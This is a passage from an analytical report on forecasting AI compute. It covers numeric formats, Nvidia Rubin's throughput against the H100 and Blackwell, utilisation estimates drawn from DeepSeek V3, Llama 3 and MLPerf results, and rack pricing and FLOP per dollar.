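The broadest evidence is Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025), which covers notable models released from 2008 to 2025. Epoch AI used a language model to search technical reports and code for the numeric format each developer trained in, and found it for 272 of 837 models. A check against 194 hand-labelled cases found eight errors. The earlier 16-bit formats, FP16 and BF16, each took about three years to reach half of new models and became the default within five. If FP8 follows that pattern, it would become standard by around 2028, and 4-bit training might follow.

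This and Epoch AI's other statement, that the major labs already train in 8 bits, can both be right despite the apparent conflict. The first models to use a new format tend to be near the frontier, often in the top tenth by training compute, so an average over all notable models lags behind the companies that buy most of the chips. Data are also missing for frontier models in particular, since the developers of many recent high-profile models did not disclose their format.

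FP8 training is well established among the large developers that have disclosed their training precision. DeepSeek said in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model mostly in FP8, and Meta said in April 2025 that it had used FP8 for Llama 4. The evidence for FP4 is thinner. In 2025 Nvidia researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4 and got results close to those of an FP8 run. At six operations per parameter per token, that is about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the 10^26 FLOP that some regulations use as a threshold. In December 2025 Nvidia announced that it was training the larger models in its Nemotron 3 family in NVFP4. Nvidia's models show that 4-bit training is possible well beyond small experiments, but they are weaker evidence of what other companies will do, because Nvidia sells the chips and has an interest in showing that the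 format works.

FP8 is the best working assumption for frontier training in 2026. But "trained in FP8" nearly always means mostly FP8. Developers keep the steps that are most sensitive to rounding errors in 16 or 32 bits, and on Rubin those steps are expensive. If a share *f* of the operations runs at each rate *P*, the average throughput is

**P = 1 ÷ (f₁/P₁ + f₂/P₂ + …)**

Suppose a developer runs 90% of the operations in FP8 and 10% in BF16. The H100's average peak is then 1.80 PFLOP/s, 9% below its pure FP8 figure. Rubin's is 13.1 PFLOP/s, 25% below, because its BF16 rate is a smaller fraction of its FP8 rate than the H100's is. Rubin's advantage over the H100 therefore falls from 8.8 times to 7.3 times.

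The effect on FP4 training is worse. With 85% of the operations in FP4 and 15% in BF16, Rubin averages 16.2 PFLOP/s, which is less than half of the 35 on the specification sheet and slightly less than its rate in pure FP8. Running the sensitive 15% in FP8 would raise the average to 30. A forecast that assumes FP4 training therefore also needs an assumption about the precision of the remaining operations. These are peak rates, before any discount for utilisation.

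Nvidia projects that Rubin can train a very large model with a quarter as many GPUs as Blackwell, which would make each GPU four times as productive. Rubin's peak throughput is 3.5 times that of the Blackwell chips in Nvidia's racks in FP8 or FP4, but only 1.6 times in BF16. The projection therefore depends on low-precision training, plus some gain from faster memory and networking. A buyer with BF16 training code should expect much less than a fourfold gain. In *Vera Rubin NVL72*, a practitioner's reading of the January 2026 specifications, chuanli11 guessed that most existing software would run 1.5 to 2 times faster than on Blackwell Ultra. Rubin has about 1.6 times as many transistors, so one would expect roughly that speedup without a change in number format.

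### Inference needs a second number

Running a finished model puts different demands on a chip, and it happens in two phases. In the first, the chip processes the user's whole input at once, so each parameter it reads from memory is used in many calculations, and arithmetic speed is usually the limit. In the second, the chip generates the output one token at a time and has to read the active parameters again for each new token. Nvidia describes this phase as "fundamentally memory subsystem bound" and says that AI agents spend more of their time in it.

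A model with *N* parameters stored in *b* bits takes up N × b/8 bytes. If the chip has to read all of them for every step, its maximum number of steps per second is its memory bandwidth divided by that size. A 70-billion-parameter model in 8 bits takes up 70 gigabytes, so an H100 can do at most 3.35 trillion ÷ 70 billion ≈ 48 steps per second. Rubin can do at most 274 in 8 bits, or 549 in 4 bits, because the model is then half as large. Rubin's 4-bit maximum is 11.5 times the H100's 8-bit maximum, while the same comparison using only arithmetic speed would give a ratio of 17.7.

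Operators narrow the gap by serving many users together, so that reading the parameters once can produce a token for each user. But each user's conversation also takes up memory that the chip has to read. An H100 needs to perform about 590 operations for every byte it reads to keep its FP8 units fully busy. Rubin needs about 910 in FP8 and 1,820 in FP4, so memory becomes the bottleneck more easily when the arithmetic uses fewer bits.

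An inference forecast should therefore use the throughput for the format in which operators serve models. It should also record memory bandwidth and the date of that figure, because manufacturers can revise it. Nvidia gave 22 terabytes per second for Rubin in July 2026, but by November its specification table listed 19.2. This 13% reduction lowers Rubin's bandwidth from 2.8 to 2.4 times Blackwell's.

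Measured gains can exceed both the peak-throughput and bandwidth ratios. In SemiAnalysis' *Qwen3.5 397B on AgentX*, a test of a large model on long agent tasks, a B300 running in FP4 gave 12 times the performance per dollar of an H100. The B300's peak throughput in FP4 is only 6.8 times the H100's in FP8, and its bandwidth advantage is 4.8-fold after allowing for the model's smaller size in FP4. Both advantages are smaller per dollar because a B300 costs more. Its much larger memory probably accounts for a good part of the remaining gain, because the chip can hold more users' conversations at once. SemiAnalysis points out that both the hardware and the number format changed between the two runs, so the result describes what an operator can buy today and doesn't isolate the improvement in the chip.

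Epoch AI has responded by building a separate index for inference. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips by their memory and the links between them as well as by FLOP/s. The 4.6-fold annual growth in capacity for running agents comes from this index, while 8-bit compute grew only 2.6-fold a year. A forecast of how many AI agents the world could run in 2028 would be far too low if it used the growth rate for 8-bit compute.

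### Growth rates, and whether fewer bits count as progress

A growth rate should be calculated using the same number format throughout. Comparing the H100 in BF16, the usual training format when it came out, with Rubin in FP4, its headline format, gives a 35-fold improvement, or 2.4-fold a year over the roughly four years between the two chips. The improvement was 1.7-fold a year in FP8 and 1.4-fold in BF16. Extended to 2030, the mixed-format rate multiplies throughput per chip by another 35, while the BF16 rate multiplies it by 4.

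Even counting in one fixed number format can mislead when a vendor speeds up some formats more than others. If Nvidia ships as many Rubin packages as it did B300s, the total throughput it ships will rise 3.9-fold in 8-bit operations but 1.8-fold in 16-bit ones. Epoch AI's 8-bit series is therefore likely to show a surge in 2027 that would mostly be absent from a 16-bit series. It makes sense to compute both series and to be suspicious of any trend that appears in only one.

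For a developer, all of the throughput gain from lower-precision formats can be real progress. If a model trained in 8 bits is as good as one trained in 16, the developer gets twice as much training for the same money and electricity. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* attributes a 12-fold reduction over ten years in the power needed for a given amount of training compute to more efficient hardware, and a further 8-fold reduction to lower-precision formats. A 2016 forecast of available compute that left out lower precision would have been far too low.

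But if each halving of precision doubles throughput, an 8-fold gain takes three halvings, and only two remain between 4 bits and 1. Four bits can distinguish just 16 values, and Epoch AI already describes stable training at such low precision as a challenge. Nvidia has also gained some of the speed by taking silicon away from other formats, which it can do only until those units are gone. It cut the 64-bit units in the B300, and Rubin has hardly any INT8 throughput left.

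Epoch AI's two factors together give a 96-fold gain in ten years, or 1.58-fold a year. Without the gain from number formats, the rate is 1.28-fold a year. Over four years, the combined rate gives a 6.2-fold gain and the lower rate gives 2.7-fold. A forecaster who projects the combined rate to 2030 is assuming, probably without noticing, that developers will keep finding smaller formats that work as well as the old ones.

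The limit probably won't bind before 2030, because training has yet to move from FP8 to FP4. FP8 hardware arrived with the H100, and under Epoch AI's adoption pattern FP8 becomes standard about five years later. FP4 hardware arrived with Blackwell, about two years after the H100, so the same lag would make FP4 standard in about 2030. Nvidia's own 4-bit models suggest it could happen sooner.

Unlike a new generation of chips, that change would speed up hardware that companies already own. A Rubin installed in 2026 could train up to twice as fast once its owner had software that worked in FP4, and a B300 up to three times as fast. Using 35 PFLOP/s for Rubin from the day it ships would count this gain years too early for most training, and using FP8 throughout the forecast would leave it out entirely. It is better to build the hardware projection in FP8 and apply the format change as a separate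 multiplier, with its own date and probability. For Feynman, the multiplier should stop at FP4 unless someone shows that large models can train at lower precision.

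## From peak to delivered throughput

A Rubin GPU peaks at 17.5 PFLOP/s in FP8, but no training run will sustain that. Two of the best-documented runs on previous generations of hardware achieved about a sixth of their chips' peak FP8 rate. Forecasters have to estimate this fraction, and whether it is changing, to predict what installed chips can do.

### Why chips fall short

Some of the loss happens inside the chip. In December 2024, SemiAnalysis timed large matrix multiplications, the operation accelerators do best, and got about 720 TFLOP/s from an H100 rated at 989 in BF16. AMD's MI300X, rated at 1,307, reached about 620. The MI300X therefore delivered less than 0.9 times the H100's throughput on this test, despite a peak rating 1.3 times as high.

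Power limits account for part of the gap. A chip that runs all its arithmetic units at once reaches its power limit and lowers its clock speed to stay within it. Heat has a smaller effect. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, throughput varied by 1–2% over the day with the temperature. Nvidia's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* (2026) reports that GB300 racks train up to 1.6 times as fast as GB200 racks, and attributes the gain to a higher power limit, FP4 and more memory.

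Chips also spend time waiting for data. Some steps in a model do very little arithmetic on each number they read, so the arithmetic units sit idle until more data arrives from memory. In a large run, thousands of chips also have to exchange results at every step, and the slowest link delays all of them. Engineers try to overlap these exchanges with computation, but some of the communication always adds to the run time.

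Failures also reduce delivered throughput. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of Llama 3 training, about one every three hours, and still kept the cluster training more than 90% of the time. At the same failure rate per chip, a run on 100,000 GPUs would stop every half hour.

Finally, software is slow when a chip is new. Each operation on a GPU needs a small program called a kernel, and kernels written for Hopper, the H100's generation, did not run on Blackwell. Ibarra and colleagues expect this problem to be smaller for Rubin because it can run Blackwell's kernels, although engineers will still need to retune them to reach full speed.

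### Working out MFU from a published run

Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) combines most of these losses in one number. It is the arithmetic the model mathematically needs, divided by what the chips could have done at peak in the same time:

**MFU = 6 × N × D ÷ (chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s)**

Here *N* is the number of parameters each token uses and *D* is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Two of these, a multiplication and an addition, are needed for the model's prediction, and about four more are needed to correct the parameters.

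DeepSeek's technical report on V3 gives the figures needed to estimate delivered throughput. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only some of its parameters, 37 billion of 671 billion. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens using 2,048 H800s for about 54 days.

- Arithmetic needed: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP
- Chip-seconds: 2,048 × 54.2 days × 86,400 ≈ 9.6 × 10^9
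- Delivered per chip: 3.3 × 10^24 ÷ 9.6 × 10^9 ≈ 343 TFLOP/s

The H800 has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100, so the MFU is 17% against the FP8 peak of 1,979 TFLOP/s. Against the BF16 peak it is 35%. DeepSeek trained mostly in FP8, so 17% is the fairer description, but both numbers describe the same run. (The formula leaves out part of the work in attention, which would raise either figure by roughly a seventh.)

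Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model is a useful comparison because it was so different. It has 405 billion parameters, all active for every token, and was trained in BF16. Meta reported an MFU of 38–43%. Applying the formula to its 15.6 trillion tokens and 30.8 million GPU-hours gives 341 TFLOP/s per chip, or an MFU of 35%. The reported range describes the cluster while it was running normally, but the GPU-hour total also includes time lost to interruptions and possibly some later fine-tuning.

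Two very different runs each got about 340 TFLOP/s per Hopper chip. A forecaster who counts H100-equivalents by their FP8 peak should therefore start from about 17% of that peak. Applying Meta's published 40% to an FP8 total would overstate delivered compute by more than a factor of two. This mistake is easy to make because published MFUs often leave out the number format.

### The roofline

The roofline calculation shows whether arithmetic or memory limits a workload. If a chip has peak throughput *P* and memory bandwidth *B*, and the workload does *I* operations for each byte it reads, then

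**Delivered throughput ≤ the smaller of P and B × I**

Arithmetic limits throughput only when *I* exceeds P ÷ B. For an H100 in FP8, that ratio is 1,979 trillion ÷ 3.35 trillion, or about 590 operations per byte. The table gives the same ratio for newer chips and other formats.

| Operations per byte needed | H100 | B200 | B300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 295 | 281 | 281 | 208 |
| FP8 | 591 | 563 | 563 | 911 |
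| FP4 | – | 1,125 | 1,688 | 1,823 |

Suppose a workload does 100 operations per byte. An H100 can deliver at most 335 TFLOP/s on it, which is 17% of its FP8 peak. Rubin can deliver at most 1,920 TFLOP/s, which is 11% of its peak. That is 5.7 times the H100's throughput, matching the increase in bandwidth, but a forecast based on peak throughput would use a factor of 8.8.

Large-scale training usually does enough operations per byte in its main matrix multiplications to exceed the threshold, but generating text often doesn't. Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues (2025), in *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends*, note that generative models rely more on multiplying a matrix by a single vector, which takes fewer operations per byte than multiplying two matrices. Serving many users together raises the operations per byte by combining their vectors into a matrix. In FP8, each parameter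 takes one byte and is used in two operations for each user's next token, so an H100 needs about 295 simultaneous users to reach its arithmetic limit and Rubin needs about 455. Rubin's number is the same in FP4, because its peak rate doubles while each parameter takes half as many bytes.

Mixture-of-experts models need far more simultaneous users to keep the hardware busy. DeepSeek V3 sends each token to 8 of 256 specialised blocks, or experts, so the average expert processes only one token in 32. Keeping every expert busy enough would take about 9,500 simultaneous users on H100s and 14,600 on Rubins. This makes a rack in which 72 GPUs can pool their users appealing.

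Pooling doesn't help with users' own conversations, because the chip has to read each conversation's cache of earlier text separately. These caches are long for AI agents. In SemiAnalysis's AgentX benchmark, which replays recorded coding sessions, the median request to one large DeepSeek model had 88,000 tokens of input and 413 of output. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that B300s serving 384 sessions at once held 91% of the reusable text in their own memory. B200s, which have less memory, held 73% with about half as many sessions. The chips have to fetch the rest from slower memory or process it again.

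The roofline is only an upper limit. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* consider one user on a server with eight B200s, running GLM-5 in FP4. The server can read 64 terabytes per second and needs about 21 gigabytes per token, which would allow 3,047 tokens per second. The best result from standard software on short inputs was 256 tokens per second. Starting and synchronising thousands of kernels takes up most of the time, and memory latency, the delay before data begin to arrive, has not improved from one generation to the next, so faster memory alone won't close this gap on Rubin. Specialised software that runs the whole model as one kernel reached 494 tokens per second in FP8, where the limit is half as high.

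### Measured training speed

Software can raise MFU a lot after a chip launches. In SemiAnalysis's 2025 training benchmarks, MFU for a GPT-3-sized model on 128 H100s rose from 34% to 54% in BF16 and from about 30% to 40% in FP8. These gains came on the same hardware during 2024, the chip's second year in volume. Because the cluster was small and healthy, the results are closer to an upper limit than to what a frontier run achieves.

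For Blackwell, Nvidia's 2026 paper on its Megatron Core training software reports 1,048 TFLOP/s per GPU on GB200 and 1,233 on GB300 for a model with DeepSeek V3's design. The chips in both racks peak at about 5 PFLOP/s in FP8, so these are MFUs of 21% and 25%. Nvidia's figures come from its own tuned test runs, while DeepSeek's 17% is an average over two months.

The main public tests of training speed are the MLPerf rounds organised by MLCommons, an industry consortium. Companies run the tests on their own machines and MLCommons reviews the entries. The score is the time taken to train a model to a set accuracy, so it is a poor measure of chip performance unless one also considers the number of chips used. The table combines results that Nvidia published in November 2025, June 2026 and November 2026 (Nvidia, 2026).

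| Round | Model | GPUs | Minutes | GPU-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1 | Llama 3.1 405B | 5,120 Blackwell | 10 | 51,200 |
| 6.0 | Llama 3.1 405B | 8,192 GB200 | 7.07 | 57,900 |
| 6.0 | DeepSeek V3 | 8,192 GB300 | 2.02 | 16,500 |
| 6.1 | DeepSeek V3 | 1,024 GB300 | 8.03 | 8,200 |
| 6.1 | DeepSeek V3 | 1,024 Rubin | 4.14 | 4,200 |

The record training time for Llama 3.1 405B fell by 29% between MLPerf rounds, but the work took 13% more GPU time. On DeepSeek V3, eight times as many GB300s finished only four times as fast. Networking accounts for some of the lost efficiency. Some is probably because larger clusters train on bigger batches and then need more data to reach the same accuracy. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports about 97% scaling efficiency for Rubin, but only from 256 to 1,024 GPUs. The benchmark runs last only a few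 minutes, so they can't be used to estimate the effect of failures.

The last two rows are the cleanest comparison of Rubin with its predecessor because they use the same model and number of GPUs in the same round. Rubin was 1.9 times as fast. On the other six benchmarks, which used 64 to 128 GPUs, Nvidia reports speedups of 1.4 to 1.6 times. Four of these are at the low end of the 1.5 to 2 times that chuanli11 had guessed for most existing software, and the other two are just below that range.

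Rubin's peak is 3.5 times that of GB300 in FP8 and about 2.3 times in FP4. Whichever format Nvidia used, the measured gain is smaller than the increase in peak, so Rubin's utilisation started out lower than GB300's. If GB300's 1,233 TFLOP/s is typical, a gain of 1.5 to 2 times puts Rubin at roughly 1,850 to 2,470 TFLOP/s, or 11–14% of its FP8 peak. That is 5 to 7 times what DeepSeek got from an H800, while Rubin's specified peak is 8.8 times the H800's.

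The MLPerf gains don't rule out Nvidia's projection that Rubin can train a model with a quarter as many GPUs, because the baseline in Nvidia's datasheet is the older GB200 rack. Multiplying Rubin's best gain over GB300 by GB300's best gain over GB200 gives a total gain of about 3.2 times, or 2.4 times with a typical Rubin gain. The software will also improve, and Nvidia has already got faster times by rerunning three of the benchmarks with newer software, though MLCommons hasn't verified those results.

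### Taking apart a tenfold claim

Before launch, Nvidia promised that Rubin would deliver up to ten times Blackwell's inference throughput per megawatt, at a tenth of the cost per token. In July 2026 CoreWeave published a test of DeepSeek R1 that matched the throughput claim. Rubin racks produced ten times as many tokens per megawatt as GB200 racks when each user received about 150 tokens per second.

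Ibarra and colleagues noted that the GB200 results dated from 2025, and compared CoreWeave's Rubin data with their own newer tests. Every test used 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. The table shows Rubin's advantage, using ranges where they described the trend but gave no exact value.

| Rubin compared with | Low speeds | 150 tokens/s per user | 200 tokens/s per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200, 2025 software, per megawatt | under 3 | 10 | 6 |
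| GB300, July 2026 software, per megawatt | 2 | 2–4 | 4 |
| GB200, 2025 software, per dollar | just over 2 | 8 | 5 |
| GB200, July 2026 software, per dollar | 1.5 | 1.5–3 | 3 |

The last two rows are the most informative because only the software on the older machine changes. A year of software updates made GB200 between 2.7 and 5.3 times as productive at 150 tokens per second. Those updates account for more of the eightfold advantage than anything in Rubin's hardware.

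Rubin's specifications account fairly well for its advantage at low speeds. It has 3.5 times GB200's dense FP4 throughput and about 2.4 times its memory bandwidth. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that Rubin costs $3.57 per GPU-hour to own and run, against $1.84 for GB200. Per dollar, Rubin therefore has 1.8 times the arithmetic throughput and 1.2 times the bandwidth, and the measured advantage of 1.5 lies between them. The two gains don't multiply because, in the roofline model, the lower of the two limits caps performance. The number format contributes nothing, since both machines ran in FP4, and CoreWeave doesn't seem to have used the sparsity feature behind Rubin's headline 50 PFLOP/s. The remaining advantage at higher speeds, a factor of up to two, probably comes from Rubin's faster links between GPUs and its ability to keep serving larger groups of users at speeds where Blackwell can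 serve only a few.

That last effect can produce almost any ratio. Ibarra and colleagues found a 5.4-fold advantage over GB300 at 300 tokens per second, but only because GB300 could barely run at that speed. At 350 tokens per second, no Blackwell rack could serve the model.

Results from MLPerf's new inference test, Endpoints, show that delivered throughput can rise much more than hardware specifications. Nvidia (2026) reports that on Kimi K3, a very large model, Rubin delivered more than ten times as many tokens per kilowatt as GB300, with each user getting at least 50 tokens per second. The Rubin system handled 1,024 requests at once on 32 GPUs, while the GB300 system handled 48 requests on 48 GPUs. Rubin generated 28 times as many tokens per GPU, although each chip had only about 2.4 times the bandwidth and the same amount of memory. Most of the difference must therefore come from networking,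 software and how the operators set up each system. A more useful comparison is with the same number of requests on both systems, where Rubin answered each user three to five times as fast. MLCommons had verified the GB300 result but not yet the Rubin one.

Newer claims are larger. Nvidia measured up to 30 times GB300's throughput per megawatt on AgentX at 160 tokens per second, but SemiAnalysis has not yet reviewed the result. Nvidia also reports that GB300 outperforms the older H200 by up to 80 times on Kimi K3. But that model's parameters need nearly 1.5 terabytes even at 4 bits, which is more than an eight-GPU H200 server can hold. Quilici and colleagues also note that nobody has been tuning Hopper's software for the model. They saw B200 overtake AMD's MI355X in performance per dollar on one model after a single software update in August 2026.

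A forecast should not use any of these ratios as a hardware growth rate, because software also improved on the older chips. A forecaster who multiplies Rubin shipments by ten while holding Blackwell at its 2025 performance counts those software gains as hardware gains. For an inference forecast, a better starting point is Rubin's twofold advantage over GB300s running up-to-date software at ordinary speeds, with a fourfold advantage as a separate case for services that sell faster responses.

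### When the discount changes a forecast

Delivered compute is peak compute times *u*, the share of peak that the whole stock of chips delivers. If *u* is constant, a forecaster can ignore it when estimating how fast compute is growing, but not when estimating total compute. A hundred thousand Rubins running for 100 days could perform 1.5 × 10^28 operations at their FP8 peak. They would perform 1.8 × 10^27 if *u* were 12%, and 5.3 × 10^27 if it were 35%.

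When utilisation changes, growth over *n* years becomes

**g(delivered) = g(peak) × (u at the end ÷ u at the start)^(1/n)**

If peak compute grows 2.5-fold a year for four years while average utilisation falls from 20% to 14%, delivered compute grows 2.3-fold a year. The total increase is 27-fold, compared with 39-fold for peak compute.

Slow software at launch doesn't necessarily cause such a decline, even if it affects every generation. In a stock that grows 2.5-fold a year, 60% of the compute is always less than a year old. If chips deliver 12% of peak in their first year and 20% afterwards, the average is about 15%, and it stays there as long as growth is steady. The average would keep falling only if each generation settled at a lower percentage of peak than the one before. Rubin could be an example in FP8, since its arithmetic throughput grew faster than its bandwidth, but one month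 of training results isn't enough to distinguish that effect from immature software.

These ranges are all shares of the dense FP8 peak, to match totals in H100-equivalents.

| Workload | Suggested range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs, Hopper and Blackwell | 15–25% | DeepSeek, Meta, Nvidia's Megatron tests |
| Large training runs, Rubin's first year | 10–15% | MLPerf gains over GB300 |
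| Reinforcement learning | 3–12% | Judgement: much of the time goes on generating text |
| High-volume inference | 5–15% | SemiAnalysis tests |
| Fast interactive inference | 0.3–3% | SemiAnalysis and CoreWeave tests |

The inference ranges are the least certain. SemiAnalysis shows one configuration's throughput falling from about 5,900 tokens per second per GPU to 200 as the speed for each user rises from 25 to 260 tokens per second. For a model the size of GLM-5, which uses about 40 billion parameters per token, that would be a drop from roughly 10% of a B200's FP8 peak to under 0.5%. Rubin used only about 1% of its peak in CoreWeave's test at 300 tokens per second, assuming 2.5 kilowatts per GPU. A product decision about response speed can therefore change utilisation more than a new generation of chips does, so inference forecasts are better based on measured tokens per second per GPU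 at a stated speed for each user than on FLOP.

If the forecast already has a separate multiplier for developers adopting FP4, raising the training range for the same change would count its benefit twice. The Rubin range may already include some of that benefit, since Nvidia has used FP4 in MLPerf training since late 2025.

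## Projecting FLOP per dollar

Rubin has 8.8 times the H100's FP8 throughput at roughly twice the price, so a buyer gets about four times as much peak compute per dollar spent on chips. The gain per dollar is smaller when the cost includes racks or data centres, and much smaller when measured by the compute that an early Rubin training run delivers.

### Four prices for the same GPU

Nvidia doesn't publish a list price for Rubin. Tom's Hardware reports a Morgan Stanley estimate that large cloud companies pay $55,000 per Rubin GPU and about $7.8 million per Vera Rubin NVL72 rack. The rack price is higher per GPU, at about $108,000, because it also covers CPUs, memory, switches, cooling and power supplies. Some reports call the $7.8 million a "bill of materials", which normally means the manufacturer's cost, but PC Gamer explains that it is what the cloud companies pay.

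The $55,000 GPU price may not include the GPU's own HBM. Mujtaba's *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge* puts the combined cost of GPUs, CPUs and memory at $6.14 million, which is exactly the sum of 72 GPUs at $55,000, 36 CPUs at $5,000 and a separate $2 million for memory. The rack price is the safer input because it avoids this ambiguity.

Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) gives the company's potential revenue per gigawatt of data centre capacity as $18 billion with Hopper, $25 billion with Blackwell and $40 billion with Vera Rubin. A gigawatt supports 400,000 Rubins at 2.5 kilowatts of facility power each, so $40 billion is $100,000 per GPU, close to the rack estimate. The building and its electrical and cooling equipment would add $30,000 per GPU, assuming they cost $12 billion per gigawatt.

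| What the budget covers | Cost per Rubin GPU | Peak FP8 FLOP/s per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | $55,000 | 3.2 × 10^11 |
| Rack | $108,000 | 1.6 × 10^11 |
| Rack and building | $138,000 | 1.3 × 10^11 |

A forecaster who divides a company's whole data-centre budget by the chip price will overestimate its compute by a factor of 2.5.

The fourth price is the hourly rental rate, which depends on scarcity as well as cost. 东方财富网's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026), a Chinese account of Nvidia's November earnings call, reports that customers were renewing multi-year Hopper contracts at up to twice the original price and that B300 rental prices had risen more than 60% since launch. A developer that rents its chips can therefore get less compute per dollar than before, even while new chips offer buyers more. Token prices fell nearly 60% from their May level over the same period, so they are a poor guide to hardware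 prices.

### From purchase price to dollars per operation

To compare systems, a forecaster can spread the purchase price over the machine's life, add running costs, and divide by the work done:

**Cost per GPU-hour = (purchase price × annual capital charge ÷ 8,760) + (kilowatts × site cost per kilowatt-hour)**

**Dollars per 10^18 FLOP = cost per GPU-hour ÷ (delivered FLOP/s × 3,600 ÷ 10^18)**

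The annual capital charge is the yearly payment that repays the purchase with interest. Over five years at 10% interest, it is 26.4% of the price. The example below assumes a site cost of 28 cents per kilowatt-hour, made up of 8 cents for electricity and 20 cents for the building and staff.

Wing VC's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* puts the price of a GB300 rack at about $5 million, based on purchase orders from summer 2026, and its power draw at about 140 kilowatts. The example adds a fifth to that power for cooling and other overheads. For the H100, the example uses Epoch AI's 2025 chip price of $26,000 plus an assumed $9,000 for the chip's share of a server.

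| Per GPU | H100 | GB300 | Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| System price | $35,000 | $69,000 | $108,000 |
| Facility power | 1.4 kW | 2.3 kW | 2.5 kW |
| Cost per hour | $1.45 | $2.74 | $3.96 |
| Peak FP8, PFLOP/s | 1.98 | 5 | 17.5 |
| Dollars per 10^18 FLOP at peak | $0.20 | $0.15 | $0.06 |
| Share of peak delivered in training | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Dollars per 10^18 FLOP delivered | $1.01 | $0.76 | $0.63 |

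Rubin's hourly cost here is about a tenth higher than Ibarra and colleagues' estimate of $3.57. Rubin's 10% utilisation is the low end of the range for its first year. At that utilisation, one Rubin does as much work as 1.75 GB300s, in line with the MLPerf results.

Rubin costs 69% less than the H100 per peak FLOP, but only 38% less per FLOP delivered in training. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $101 million on H100s, $76 million on GB300s and $63 million on Rubins.

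GB300 and Rubin are close enough in cost per delivered FLOP that uncertainty about prices could reverse their order. Morgan Stanley puts the GB300 rack at about $4 million, and Bernstein puts the Rubin rack at $9.1 million, according to Zafar's *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million*. At those prices, 10^18 delivered FLOP cost $0.64 on GB300 and $0.72 on Rubin. Software should improve Rubin's utilisation. If it reached 15%, the cost would fall to $0.42 at the lower Rubin rack price.

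Wing VC argues that whether buying the rack pays off depends on how busy the owner keeps it and for how long. Replacing a Rubin rack after three years instead of five would raise its hourly cost by 43%, and leaving it idle 30% of the time would raise the cost of useful work by about as much.

### The trend, and whether Rubin is on it

Epoch AI estimates that average performance per inflation-adjusted dollar spent on AI chips has grown 49% a year since 2023 (90% confidence interval 36–66%), doubling every 1.7 years. Without the inflation adjustment, growth is 45% a year. Performance here means total processing performance (operations times bits). For each quarter, Epoch AI divides the combined peak performance of all the chips sold by the amount buyers spent on them, so popular chips count for more.

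The confidence interval probably understates the uncertainty in a forecast to 2030, because it comes from twelve quarters that contain one big change, the move from Hopper to Blackwell. Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year. An older Epoch AI study found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.07 years for GPUs used in machine learning, which is 40% growth a year. But GB300 offers about 37 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's P100 from 2016, which also works out at about 49% a year. Over four years, 40% growth gives a 3.8-fold gain and 49% gives 4.9-fold.

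Rubin brought in its first revenue about a year and a half after GB300. On Epoch AI's trend, FLOP per dollar would rise 1.8-fold over that time (confidence interval 1.6 to 2.1). Rubin has 2.3 times GB300's total processing performance, so whether it is on the trend depends on the two chips' prices.

| Prices used | GB300, per GPU | Rubin, per GPU | Gain per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip: Epoch AI, then Morgan Stanley | $42,000 | $55,000 | 1.8 |
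| Chip: Morgan Stanley for both | $35,000 | $55,000 | 1.5 |
| Rack: Wing VC, then Morgan Stanley | $69,000 | $108,000 | 1.5 |
| Rack: Wing VC, then Bernstein | $69,000 | $126,000 | 1.3 |
| Rack: Morgan Stanley for both | $56,000 | $108,000 | 1.2 |

Epoch AI's performance-per-dollar figure implies the $42,000 price, and Morgan Stanley's $35,000 follows from the 57% rise in GPU cost that Mujtaba reports. Only the first row is on the trend, and its gain would drop to 1.4 if the $55,000 leaves out about $15,000 of HBM. The rack rows are a harsher test because Epoch AI's trend covers only chips, but buyers also have to pay for the rest of the rack. Rubin therefore looks somewhat below trend. In FP8 alone, every gain in the table would be 50% larger, putting Rubin on or above the trend.

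### Why buyers don't get the whole gain

A seller with few competitors can base its prices on what a product is worth to customers. In the training example, a Rubin does the work of 1.75 GB300s, so its place in a rack is worth about $122,000 to a buyer who could get GB300s at $69,000. At a price of $108,000, Nvidia and its suppliers take about three-quarters of the $52,000 gain. Buyers short of electricity may pay more, because a faster chip lets them do more with the power they have.

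Nvidia reported a gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, of 74.9% for the quarter that ended in October 2026. At that margin, a $55,000 GPU would cost about $14,000 to make. Cheaper manufacturing won't lower prices much unless Nvidia chooses to pass on the savings or a competitor forces it to.

Costs are rising. Morgan Stanley estimates that a Rubin rack is priced $3.8 million higher than a GB300 rack. Memory accounts for about $1.6 million of the increase, more than the $1.4 million for the GPUs. Circuit boards went from $35,100 to $116,730 per rack, according to Mujtaba. Some of Rubin's extra throughput over the H100 also comes from its second die, which buyers have to pay for.

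### What Nvidia has said about 2027 prices

In August 2026, Nvidia told investors that memory prices had risen more than it expected and would keep rising. It forecast that its gross margin would reach a low of 71–72% in the quarter ending in January 2027, then settle at 72–73% in fiscal 2028 "as executed price increases take effect". Nvidia repeated the margin forecast in November. 东方财富网 reports that Nvidia was confident about its pricing but did not rule out adjusting prices in response to competition. Shilov writes that rising costs prompted Nvidia to revise its pricing strategy for fiscal 2028.

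Novaknown's *Nvidia Told Major Customers AI Systems Will Cost 15% More* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Vera Rubin and Grace Blackwell systems will cost over 15% more from early 2027, though Nvidia has not published the size of the increase. Adding 15% to Morgan Stanley's $7.8 million gives $9.0 million, close to Bernstein's estimate, so about $9 million seems the better assumption for a Rubin rack delivered in 2027.

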